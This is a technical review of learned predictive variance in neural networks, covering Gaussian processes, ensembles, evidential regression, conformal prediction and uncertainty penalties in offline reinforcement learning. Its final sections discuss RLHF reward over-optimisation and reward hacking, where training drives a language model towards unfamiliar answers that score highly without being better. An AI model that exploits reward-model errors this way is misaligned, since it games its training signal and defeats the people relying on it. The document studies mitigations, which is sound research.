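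The first reply does not answer the objection for regression with one target, because the variance measures distances between targets, which have one dimension, while the objection concerns distances between inputs. The MNIST result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the extrapolation relies on distances between the decoder's inputs, which are two-dimensional codes, rather than between images.

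Finding neighbours can also be slow, since comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of points. On Boston, the combined network trained in 93 seconds, compared with 479 for an ensemble. On Year, which has about 515,000 points, it took 2,454 seconds, while the ensemble took 725. Detlefsen and colleagues suggest using approximate search, which is much faster, and running the search on the processor while the graphics card trains the network.

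One reviewer wanted the failures shown on more than toy data, and another asked for a test with sparse training points, where collapse is most likely. Detlefsen and colleagues agree that underestimation, a variance that ignores the input, and poor extrapolation could each fill a separate paper, and they describe their solutions as initial ones that others could improve. Segonne and colleagues later criticised the 2018 and 2019 extrapolation architectures as hard to tune and unprincipled. The VAE re-run shows the difficulty, because a preset variance of 10 and a freely trained γ together erased everything the variance network had learned.

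## Which methods make uncertainty grow away from the data?

A Gaussian process with a suitable covariance function always becomes more uncertain far from its data, but only up to a level that its prior sets. Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks become more uncertain where functions that fit the data disagree, which they often, but not always, do outside the training data. Noise contrastive priors train a network to be uncertain just beyond its data. Evidential regression and conformal prediction are popular for the same purpose, but neither guarantees that uncertainty grows away from the data.

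### Gaussian processes return to their prior

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, a distribution over possible curves that the user chooses before seeing the data. Its covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the heights of the curve at two inputs. After observations with noise variance τ², the remaining variance of the curve at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

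where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the training inputs, K contains the covariances among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data.

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. If the kernel also falls to zero with distance, every entry of k(x) goes to zero far from the data, so the reduction vanishes and v(x) returns to the prior variance. The preset variance of Detlefsen and colleagues imitates this behaviour.

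With a single observation, a noise variance of 1 and the kernel 4·exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between inputs, the formula becomes v = 4 − 3.2·exp(−d²). The variance is 0.8 at the observation, 2.8 at a distance of 1 and 3.94 at a distance of 2. Stationarity alone does not guarantee this growth. A periodic kernel is also stationary, but its covariance returns to its maximum after every period, so the variance would fall to 0.8 again one period away.

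The formula for the variance doesn't contain the observed targets, which affect the variance only if the user fits the kernel's settings to them. So although the variance is guaranteed to grow away from the data, it may not match the size of the error. Suppose a Gaussian process on the toy data has a prior mean of zero and a total variance, including noise, of 17, the variance of the training targets. Far from the data, it predicts zero with a variance of 17, but at x = 15 the expected squared error of that prediction is about 115, nearly seven times as large.

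Exact computation with a Gaussian process requires solving a system with one equation per training point, so computing time grows with the cube of the number of points. Detlefsen and colleagues add that the choice of kernel limits what a Gaussian process can express, and that neural networks tend to predict the mean more accurately. But they also consider Gaussian processes the method that most cleanly separates noise from model uncertainty, among those they compared.

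### Ensembles rise when their members disagree

In a deep ensemble, each of M networks predicts its own mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give every network equal weight in a mixture, then approximate the mixture by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If μ̄ is the average of the predicted means, the variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the predicted variances, and the second is the disagreement between the predicted means. If three networks predict means of 1, 4 and 10, each with a variance of 0.1, the average mean is 5 and the disagreement is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14. The total variance is 14.1, even though each network predicted a variance of only 0.1.

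Where there are data, the loss pulls the networks' predicted means towards the same targets. Elsewhere, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples can make the means differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found these two sources of randomness sufficient. Training each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement, made their results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. They recommend five networks as a default.

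In one test of extrapolation, networks were trained on 20 points from y = x³ with added noise of standard deviation 3. An ensemble of variance networks gave better uncertainty than a single one, especially farther from the data. It also did better than an ensemble trained with squared error, whose only measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among its members' predictions. But these comparisons were judged from plots of a single one-dimensional curve.

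The ensemble members need not disagree, even where their predictions are wrong. With means of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, the variance in the example would be 0.107, whether or not the true value is near 5. On the toy data, suppose that every member's mean is correct at x = 10 and continues from there in a straight line. Suppose also that the slopes average the correct slope at x = 10 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 15, the disagreement adds 6.25 to the variance, while the squared error of the average mean is 3,584. The members have learned nearly the same slope from the same data, so their errors are nearly the same.

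Detlefsen and colleagues likewise warn that the ensemble members are correlated and that nobody knows how much this biases the uncertainty. The ensemble had poor coverage in the cell-counting test by Gustafsson and colleagues, which shows the practical risk. The main results of the more recent comparison by Jordahn and colleagues cover networks with a single predicted mean, not ensembles of separately trained networks, so the comparison does not settle how ensembles compare with other methods.

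### Bayesian networks and last-layer methods

A Bayesian neural network replaces fixed weights with a distribution over weights, so its uncertainty about the mean also comes from differences between the functions those weights define. This distribution, called the posterior, comes from combining a prior over the weights with the data. It has no usable formula for a large network, so every practical method approximates it.

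The Laplace approximation starts with an ordinary trained network and places a Gaussian over its weights, centred on their trained values. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which includes the penalty from the prior. A weight that the data determine sharply gets a small variance, and one that the data do not affect keeps its prior variance.

Bayesian inference over the weights can fix the problem with the ReLU unit in the previous section, which outputs zero at every training input. Suppose the mean network contains such a unit, and its output weight v has a prior variance of 0.25. The training data don't constrain v, so its variance stays at 0.25. At an input where the unit outputs 10, it adds 10² × 0.25 = 25 to the variance of the predicted mean. Ordinary training uses a single arbitrary value of v and adds nothing.

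Keeping a covariance for all the weights is expensive, so a common simplification treats only the last layer as uncertain. If φ(x) is the list of last-layer features and S is the covariance of their weights, the variance of the predicted mean is

φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

Far along a straight line, the features of a ReLU network usually grow in proportion to the distance. The standard deviation from a last-layer method then grows in proportion too, so it can keep pace with a mean that drifts away steadily. But if the features all shrink by half on an unfamiliar input, the variance falls to a quarter. Kang and colleagues observed shrinking features on rotated digits and noisy photographs, so a last-layer method could become more certain on such images.

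Uncertainty can also grow away from the data, but by far too little. If a straight line is fitted to 500 points spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 10, with a noise variance of 1, uncertainty about the line's two weights gives the predicted mean a variance of 0.002 at x = 5 and 0.026 at x = 15. The variance grows thirteenfold, but the standard deviation at x = 15 is still only 0.16, which is adequate only if the true relationship remains a straight line.

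Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, object to the usual prior, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution. This prior carries little information about the function the weights produce, so the predictions can behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs. In their one-dimensional test, the training data covered only two bands of a noisy, gently sloping sine curve. A Bayesian network with the usual prior was overconfident outside those bands. It still did much better than a plain variance network, with an average test NLL of about 10, compared with 130 million for the variance network. A network reaches a loss near 130 million if its mean is off by 1.5 and its predicted variance is about 0.00000001.

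### Training on perturbed inputs

Hafner and colleagues propose adding artificial examples that tell the network where to be uncertain. They add random noise to each training input x to get a perturbed input x̃, and penalise the network if its prediction there differs from a wide Gaussian centred on the original target. For a variance network, the loss is the usual NLL plus

γ · KL[ N(y, V) ‖ N(μ(x̃), σ²(x̃)) ]

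where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, V is the width chosen for the wide Gaussian, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when σ² = V + (y − μ)². The loss now contains terms at inputs outside the data, which the ordinary likelihood lacks, so training can raise the variance there.

These inputs are hard to choose because the region outside the data is unbounded, and no set of samples can cover it. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that requiring uncertainty near the boundary of the data is enough, because the effect will spread outwards. Their one-dimensional plots support this, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. If the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the perturbation is Gaussian, the density of perturbed inputs three standard deviations beyond the edge is only 0.13% of the density in the middle. Farther out, the penalty has little direct effect,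 and the variance again depends on how the network extrapolates.

Many perturbed inputs also land inside the data, so a strong penalty makes the error bars too wide there. If the mean is right and the curve is flat near a point where real and perturbed inputs are equally dense, then the combined loss is lowest at a variance of σ² + γV/(1 + γ), where σ² is the true noise variance. With σ² = 1 and V = 9, this gives 5.5 for γ = 1 and 1.8 for γ = 0.1. The main version by Hafner and colleagues separates noise from model uncertainty by using a Bayesian last layer for the mean and applying the penalty only to the distribution of the mean. A second version trains a classifier to label perturbed inputs as out-of-distribution and switches to a wide Gaussian for any input that gets this label.

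They tested both versions with active learning. The rule for selecting new points divides the uncertainty about the mean by the predicted noise variance, so it does not keep choosing points that are merely noisy. In the two-band test, both versions made smaller errors as they gathered data, while the networks without the penalty overfitted.

The larger test used flight-delay records with eight input variables, 700,000 flights for training and 100,000 later flights for testing. The models began with ten labelled flights and added ten at a time. The penalty gave a much lower test NLL, and the Bayesian version had the lowest RMSE. The results were not very sensitive to the amount of input noise. With the Bayesian network, the penalty improved the RMSE at every noise variance from 0.1 to 1.0 and gave the best NLL at every value below 0.6.

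When Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights, however, the Bayesian network had a test NLL of 4.38 with or without the penalty. The later flights differ only slightly from the earlier ones, so this result does not test extrapolation far from the training data. The gain with few labels shows that the penalty helps when the model has seen little of the input space. Segonne and colleagues also train on artificial inputs, called pseudo-inputs, and face the same question of where to place them.

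### Features that preserve distance

A Gaussian process or Bayesian last layer on top of a neural network can respond only to differences that the features still contain. Jordahn and colleagues call their loss representation collapse, and note that several researchers try to prevent it by regularising the features so that they preserve distances between inputs. The aim can be written as

a·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b·‖x − x′‖

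for any two inputs x and x′, with positive constants a and b. The lower limit keeps an unfamiliar input from landing on the features of a familiar one, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Combined with a Gaussian process, the lower limit guarantees a minimum variance at a given distance from the data. If the kernel from the earlier example with one observation is applied to features with a = 0.5, an input at a distance of 4 from the observation must have features at a distance of at least 2 from the observation's features, so its variance is at least 3.94. If the network gave both inputs the same features, the variance would be 0.8.

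If the network in the earlier example by Jordahn and colleagues discards x₂, no method that uses only the features can detect that an input's x₂ is extreme.

Preserving distance requires changing how the network trains, so users can't apply the method to a large model that somebody else has already trained. It also helps only if distance in the input space reflects how unfamiliar an input is. Moving a photograph's subject a few pixels can change thousands of pixel values without making the picture unusual, while an important change may affect only a few.

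### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, claim to learn both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from one network, without sampling and without any examples from outside the data. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν),  σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β)

The prediction is γ. The aleatoric variance is the expected noise variance, β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the variance of the mean, β/(ν(α − 1)). Amini and colleagues interpret ν as the number of "virtual observations" used to estimate the mean, so a small ν should indicate high epistemic uncertainty.

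Averaging over the possible means and variances gives the target a Student-t distribution, as in the third change by Detlefsen and colleagues. The training loss is its negative log-likelihood plus a penalty λ·|y − γ|·(2ν + α), which discourages the network from assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction.

In a test with y = x³, the network was trained on inputs between −4 and 4, and its epistemic uncertainty grew from the edges of that range out to ±6. On nine standard regression datasets, the method had the best test NLL or tied for it, and it made predictions about three to four times faster than an ensemble. But these datasets test the predictive distribution inside the data support, so the evidence for extrapolation at this stage came from the cubic test.

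*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the likelihood cannot separate the two uncertainties. The Student-t distribution depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so different pairs of β and ν can give the same distribution. The table shows three pairs for α = 2, all with a total variance of 2. The last column is the penalty for an error of 1, before multiplying by λ.

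| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 202 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

For any target, every row gives the same likelihood. The penalty, however, is lower for smaller ν unless the prediction is exactly right. Since noisy targets never match the prediction exactly, perfect minimisation would send ν to zero and label all the uncertainty epistemic, however many data there are, even though epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

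The method can still produce sensible-looking plots because training stops before it reaches this minimum. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 1,000 points and 50 different starting weights. Where the mean was slow to fit, large residuals pushed ν down quickly, and the residuals in the first few epochs largely determined ν's final value. The "epistemic" uncertainty therefore measured how quickly the network had learned each part of the curve. The predicted aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, which fits the argument that the likelihood determines the total uncertainty but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

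They propose using that width as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as a relative signal of epistemic uncertainty. They also divide the residual in the penalty by the width, so that noisy regions do not automatically look unfamiliar. These changes make the outputs easier to interpret, but 1/√ν still depends on how fast the network learned. At inputs outside the data, it is an extrapolation like any other network output.

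### Why a loss does not reward honest ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make a broader objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A network can learn the noise distribution because the targets are samples from it. To learn a distribution over possible noise distributions, it would need samples of those distributions, and the data contain none because each input has only one true distribution.

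Some networks output a distribution over candidate distributions and are trained on the average loss of candidates drawn from it. For a coin, this training leads to full certainty that the chance of heads is 70%, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or 7,000 in 10,000. The same problem arises in regression with a known noise variance σ². If the network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the mean, with centre m and variance v, the average squared-error term is ((y − m)² + v)/(2σ²). This is always lowest at v = 0, so minimising it pushes the network towards complete certainty about the mean.

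A bonus for spreading out the belief prevents this, but its strength λ then controls how uncertain the learned belief is. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the entropy of the learned belief on a scale from 0 to 9.97 bits. After ten tosses it was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 for λ = 0.1 and 9.96 for λ = 10. After 100,000 tosses it was still 4.9 for λ = 10. The bonus applies to every data point, so its relative weight does not shrink as more data are collected, whereas that of an ordinary prior does.

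These theorems concern classification and do not apply directly to evidential regression, which averages the candidate distributions before taking the logarithm. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* extends the definition of a proper scoring rule to distributions over candidate distributions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the scoring-rule paper shows the existing losses are not proper for regression either. They also prove that the four parameters of evidential regression are not unique.

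One proposed standard for judging evidential models is the spread of predictions from ordinary networks that each train on a fresh data set of the same size. In a classification experiment using this standard, the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the predictions covered inputs up to 1. The evidential models differed substantially from the standard, especially where there were no data, and changing λ did not fix this. Regression experiments gave similar results. But the standard also has a weakness, because networks trained on fresh data can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

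Defenders of the approach mostly answer that the uncertainty estimates don't have to be exact. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a model only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, and Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the strong results on such tasks. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, similarly interpret the methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs that work despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates relevance from users' clicks, acknowledges that a point mass minimizes its loss. It uses an entropy bonus and early stopping to keep the belief spread out, and treats the result as a useful heuristic.

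*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a different fault. It shows that the gradient can vanish where the predicted uncertainty is high, so the network stops learning from those points, and it adds a term to the loss to prevent this. Better training on the observed points does not by itself determine how to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Ranking cases by epistemic uncertainty can be good enough for choosing which to send to a human expert, but an error bar also requires the size of that uncertainty, which the likelihood does not determine.

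### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. For a variance network it works as follows:

1. On n calibration points that played no part in training, compute the scores |y − μ(x)|/σ(x).
2. For 90% intervals, find the score q whose rank from the bottom is 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 points this is the 90th smallest.
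3. For a new input, predict the interval from μ(x) − qσ(x) to μ(x) + qσ(x).

The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most q with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the noise is not Gaussian and the predicted variance is wrong.

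An input from outside the data support breaks conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption. Its interval is q times the standard deviation the network predicts there, so if the predicted variance falls to nearly zero, the interval does too. Conformal prediction rescales the error bars but does not itself make them grow with distance from the data. The adjusted intervals of Gustafsson and colleagues use the same idea, and their coverage fell when the test images changed.

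The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. Suppose that 5% of inputs, in calibration and in use, belong to a rare group on which the intervals always miss. If the intervals contain 94.7% of the targets in the common group, the overall coverage is still 90%.

Weighted conformal prediction can handle some changes in the input distribution. It weights each calibration score by w(x), the density of the new inputs at x divided by the density of the calibration inputs at x. It works only if the relation between inputs and targets stays the same, the user knows w(x) or can estimate it well, and the calibration data cover every region that new inputs come from.

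The new input also receives a weight, and if that weight is more than 10% of the total, a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide. With 99 calibration points of weight 1, this happens once the new weight exceeds 11. At x = 15 on the toy data, the calibration density is zero and the density ratio is infinite, so the method gives an infinite interval. This correctly reflects the lack of calibration data there, but it does not help an engineer who needs a finite margin. Estimating the ratio also requires a sample of the new inputs, which a user with one unfamiliar case does not have.

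## What happens when a planner or a reward model relies on the predicted variance?

A planner searches for actions with a high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions are errors, often outside the training data. A penalty on uncertainty protects the planner from these errors only if the predicted variance is high there. In simulated robots, the learned variance followed the model's errors well enough to be useful. The evidence is weaker for language models, where reward models often use the variance to represent disagreement between human raters.

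### How search finds the errors

Suppose a planner chooses among 100 actions with the same true reward, and the errors in their predicted rewards are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction is too high by about 2.5 on average. Because errors tend to be larger outside the training data, the planner often chooses an action there. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where training can move the model towards unfamiliar answers that score highly without being better.

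The usual defence is to choose actions by a penalised reward

r̃ = r − λu

where r is the predicted reward, u is a measure of uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies it with λ = 1 to one familiar and one unfamiliar action. The familiar action has a predicted standard deviation of 1. For the unfamiliar one, the table compares a standard deviation of 7, which matches the error, with a collapsed one of 0.1.

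| Action | True reward | Predicted reward | Penalised, realistic SD | Penalised, collapsed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7.9 |

The planner chooses the familiar action and receives 5 when the standard deviation is realistic, but chooses the unfamiliar action and receives 1 when it has collapsed. In the collapsed case, a stronger penalty favors the unfamiliar action even more, because it mainly lowers the familiar action's score. At λ = 3, the familiar action scores 2 and the unfamiliar one scores 7.7.

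Even a rare variance collapse can cause harm. Suppose 1% of unfamiliar actions have both an inflated predicted reward and a collapsed variance. A random choice among unfamiliar actions would pick one of these 1% of the time, but a search through 500 independently drawn ones would find at least one about 99% of the time.

### MOPO

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed record of past behaviour. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains seven variance networks on such a record to predict the next state and the reward. It then trains the policy on steps simulated by these networks, and sets u to the largest of the seven predicted standard deviations.

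Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return, the sum of penalised rewards along a simulated path, is a lower bound on the policy's true return. The proof requires u to be at least as large as the error of the simulated dynamics at every state and action, and λ to be large enough to convert that error into lost reward. A collapsed variance violates the first condition. They acknowledge that their practical choice of u has no theoretical guarantee.

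MOPO's penalty formula contains only the predicted standard deviations, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods like MOPO as disagreement between networks. Yu and colleagues tested disagreement between the predicted means as an alternative. In two of their tests, the task differed from the one used to collect the recorded data. The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to jump while running, and the four-legged Ant had to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead. The table gives the average return over six training runs, with standard deviations.

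| Penalty | HalfCheetah, original goal | Walker2d, original goal | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted SD | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement between means | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

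On the new goals, penalising the learned variance worked at least as well as penalising disagreement, and on the jumping task it matched a penalty based on the true error. The benefit over no penalty is clearest for the Ant. On the jumping task, the runs without a penalty varied greatly, and MBPO, the unpenalised algorithm that MOPO extends, averaged 2,971.

The method's average return fell as the Ant had to turn further from its recorded direction. At 45 degrees it was 2,571, somewhat below the return of the best recorded run. At 60 degrees it was 841, less than half that run's return, and at 90 degrees it was −503. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO cannot generalise to states completely outside the data. They do not report the predicted variances in these tests, so the penalty may have been too small, or the networks may have had no useful information about the new direction.

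### Does the penalty follow the model's error?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties with the true error of the predicted next state. They did this in two ways:

1. They trained the networks on data from one policy and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot.
2. They trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty, and selected those whose return the model overestimated most. They then replayed each simulated state and action in the real simulator to find the true next state.

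The second test reproduces the effect of optimisation, because the selected policies exploit the model's errors. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error for five of the penalties. A value of 1 means that ranking the transitions by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means no relation.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
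|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted SD (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble SD | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble SD, which combines the predicted variances with the disagreement between means, was slightly better than the learned variance alone. On HalfCheetah, all three leading penalties became less reliable when a policy exploited the model. If the relation between penalty and error is roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.78 means that the transition with the higher penalty has the larger error in 79% of random pairs, and 0.58 means 70%. On Hopper, the penalties did not become less reliable.

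These policies were trained without a penalty, so they exploited only the predicted reward. Training with a penalty also rewards a policy for finding errors with a low predicted variance, so the correlations could be lower in practice.

A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough. On one Hopper data set, MOPO scored about 25 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Lu and colleagues kept the same kind of penalty but raised λ from 1 to 39, the length of the simulated paths from 5 steps to 43 and the number of networks from 7 to 12. The score rose to 106. They changed all three settings together, so the gain may not come from the stronger penalty alone. They also found the settings by trying policies in the simulator, which someone with only recorded data could not do.

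### Why the learned variance does well here

These simulators are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and the targets contain no noise. The residual error comes entirely from misfit, as nearly all of it did in Nix and Weigend's laser record. Maximizing the likelihood therefore trains the variance output to be high where the model predicts badly, as the penalty requires.

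Collapse on the training data was also unlikely. Each network had roughly 100,000 weights, while the larger data sets held one or two million transitions, so the predicted mean could not pass through every target.

Using several networks gives some protection outside the training data. If each of seven networks independently had a 50% chance of predicting too small a variance at some input, all seven would do so only 0.8% of the time. But taking the maximum may not be essential. On the jumping task, the average of the seven standard deviations worked as well as the largest, perhaps because one very large value also raises the average.

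Many of the errors may also have occurred close to the training data. Lu and colleagues give an example where the simulated states closely resembled the training data but the predicted next state was badly wrong. In a broader test, the learned variance was better at detecting large errors than at detecting distance from the data. A transition among the 10% with the largest errors had a higher penalty than one of the other transitions 89% of the time. For the 10% of transitions farthest from the training data, the figure was 76%.

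For planning, detecting prediction errors is more useful than detecting distance from the training data, because a policy can safely enter an unfamiliar state if the model predicts it well. But these results mostly support the variance as a measure of misfit in and near the training data, and don't show that it rises reliably further away.

Noisy environments would be harder for a planner that subtracts λ times the predicted standard deviation from the predicted reward. Suppose a well-studied action has an average reward of 5, known almost exactly, with noise of standard deviation 3. At λ = 1 its penalised score is 2, and more data would not remove the penalty. The planner would therefore prefer a noiseless action worth 3, even if only the average matters.

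*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) therefore treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately when adjusting a robot's safety controller. The method first rejects any setting for which an ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold set with conformal prediction, then checks the remaining settings for risk from noise. MOPO's simpler penalty, the largest predicted standard deviation, is still used in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which warns that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data.

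### A reward model with a variance output

A reward model scores a language model's answers by predicting how people would judge them. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds a mean and a variance output to an eight-billion-parameter language model. The model is trained on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers scored for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. It predicts a Gaussian for each attribute, and its uncertainty is the sum of the variances. Lou and colleagues intend this to capture variation in human preferences. But the likelihood compares each prediction with only one score per attribute, so the variance again combines that variation with the error in the predicted mean.

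Lou and colleagues also tried a squared-error loss on random draws from the predicted Gaussian. Like the averaged losses that Bengs and colleagues criticise, this loss is always lowest at zero variance, and the predicted standard deviation σ shrank to about 0.01 in training. Even so, this version ranked answers best on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. With one base model, it scored 92.9, compared with 92.0 for a model without a variance and 91.7 for likelihood training. With another base model, the scores were 89.9, 88.3 and 87.6, in the same order. Likelihood training ranked answers slightly worse than the model without a variance, but Lou and colleagues used it for their uncertainty tests because it kept σ at a reasonable size.

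The test on unfamiliar inputs used random multiplications, such as 233 × 6124, each followed by an answer. The predicted variance was much larger on these than on conversations from the training data. The paper's appendix lists only three examples of each kind, and all three multiplication answers are correct. Bare numbers also differ from conversations in length, style and subject. The result shows that the variance can respond to an obvious change in the input, but not that it would rise on the kind of fluent, misleading answer that optimisation might produce.

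The training results are more encouraging. Lou and colleagues penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model with the original. Without the penalty, the trained model won 60.2% of comparisons. All three thresholds gave a higher win rate, and the loosest gave the highest. In a second experiment, the language model learned from pairs of better and worse answers chosen by the reward model. Training on all the pairs made the language model worse, but training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty improved it.

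Filtering by variance improved the final answers, but the experiments don't show why. Lou and colleagues don't report a comparison with discarding half the pairs at random, and they don't track answer quality as the reward rises. Either would help to show whether filtering prevented over-optimisation or helped by removing poor training examples.

### Learning a variance from comparisons

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores, which makes the variance harder to determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assigns each answer a Gaussian with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

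Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

with Φ as in the CRPS formula. With a difference of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1, this probability is 76%. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves it unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the overall scale. Standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.41 also give 76%, so a single comparison cannot show which answer is the uncertain one.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also learns means and standard deviations from comparisons. It measures an answer's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of recent answers, and subtracts a penalty based on this overlap. The paper claims that the penalty delays the point where further training worsens performance, which would be direct evidence that it reduces over-optimisation. But an unfamiliar answer with an inflated mean and a small standard deviation would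 overlap little with the others, so the penalty would barely affect it.

### Disagreement is not ignorance

Suppose half of all raters give an answer 1 point and the other half give it 5. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2, but after 100 ratings the average is known to within about 0.2. A penalty on this variance steers the language model away from divisive answers, which may be desirable, but the penalty does not protect against errors in the predicted average. If an answer is unlike anything in the training data, raters might instead all agree that it is bad while the reward model predicts a high score with a small variance.

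*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement between human raters by the spread of several ratings for each case, and separately measures ignorance by the spread between several value networks. The method assumes that these uncertainties limit how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails if the raters agree and the networks share the same error.

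*RewardUQ* (2026) focuses on epistemic uncertainty and requires reward models to give upper and lower confidence bounds that are calibrated against the true preference probabilities. Other methods train several reward models and either use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance between the scores from the mean score. As with any ensemble, this helps only where the models disagree.

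A correct variance can be valuable. In a three-option example from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ignoring the variance gave a 39% chance of choosing a worse policy than the initial one, while taking it into account reduced that chance to 0.15%. But the three options are fixed, so the example has no unfamiliar inputs and does not test whether a network can predict the variance correctly for a new answer.

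Predicted variance can raise or lower the adjusted reward, depending on the principle used to derive it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives both adjustments for a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging over the possible rewards gives μ + σ²/(2β), which favours uncertain answers. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Guarding against an unfavourable reward distribution gives μ − σ²/(2τ), which penalises uncertain answers, with τ controlling the degree of caution. If the predicted variance has collapsed to zero, both formulas reduce to μ, and the language model trains on the predicted reward as if it were certain.
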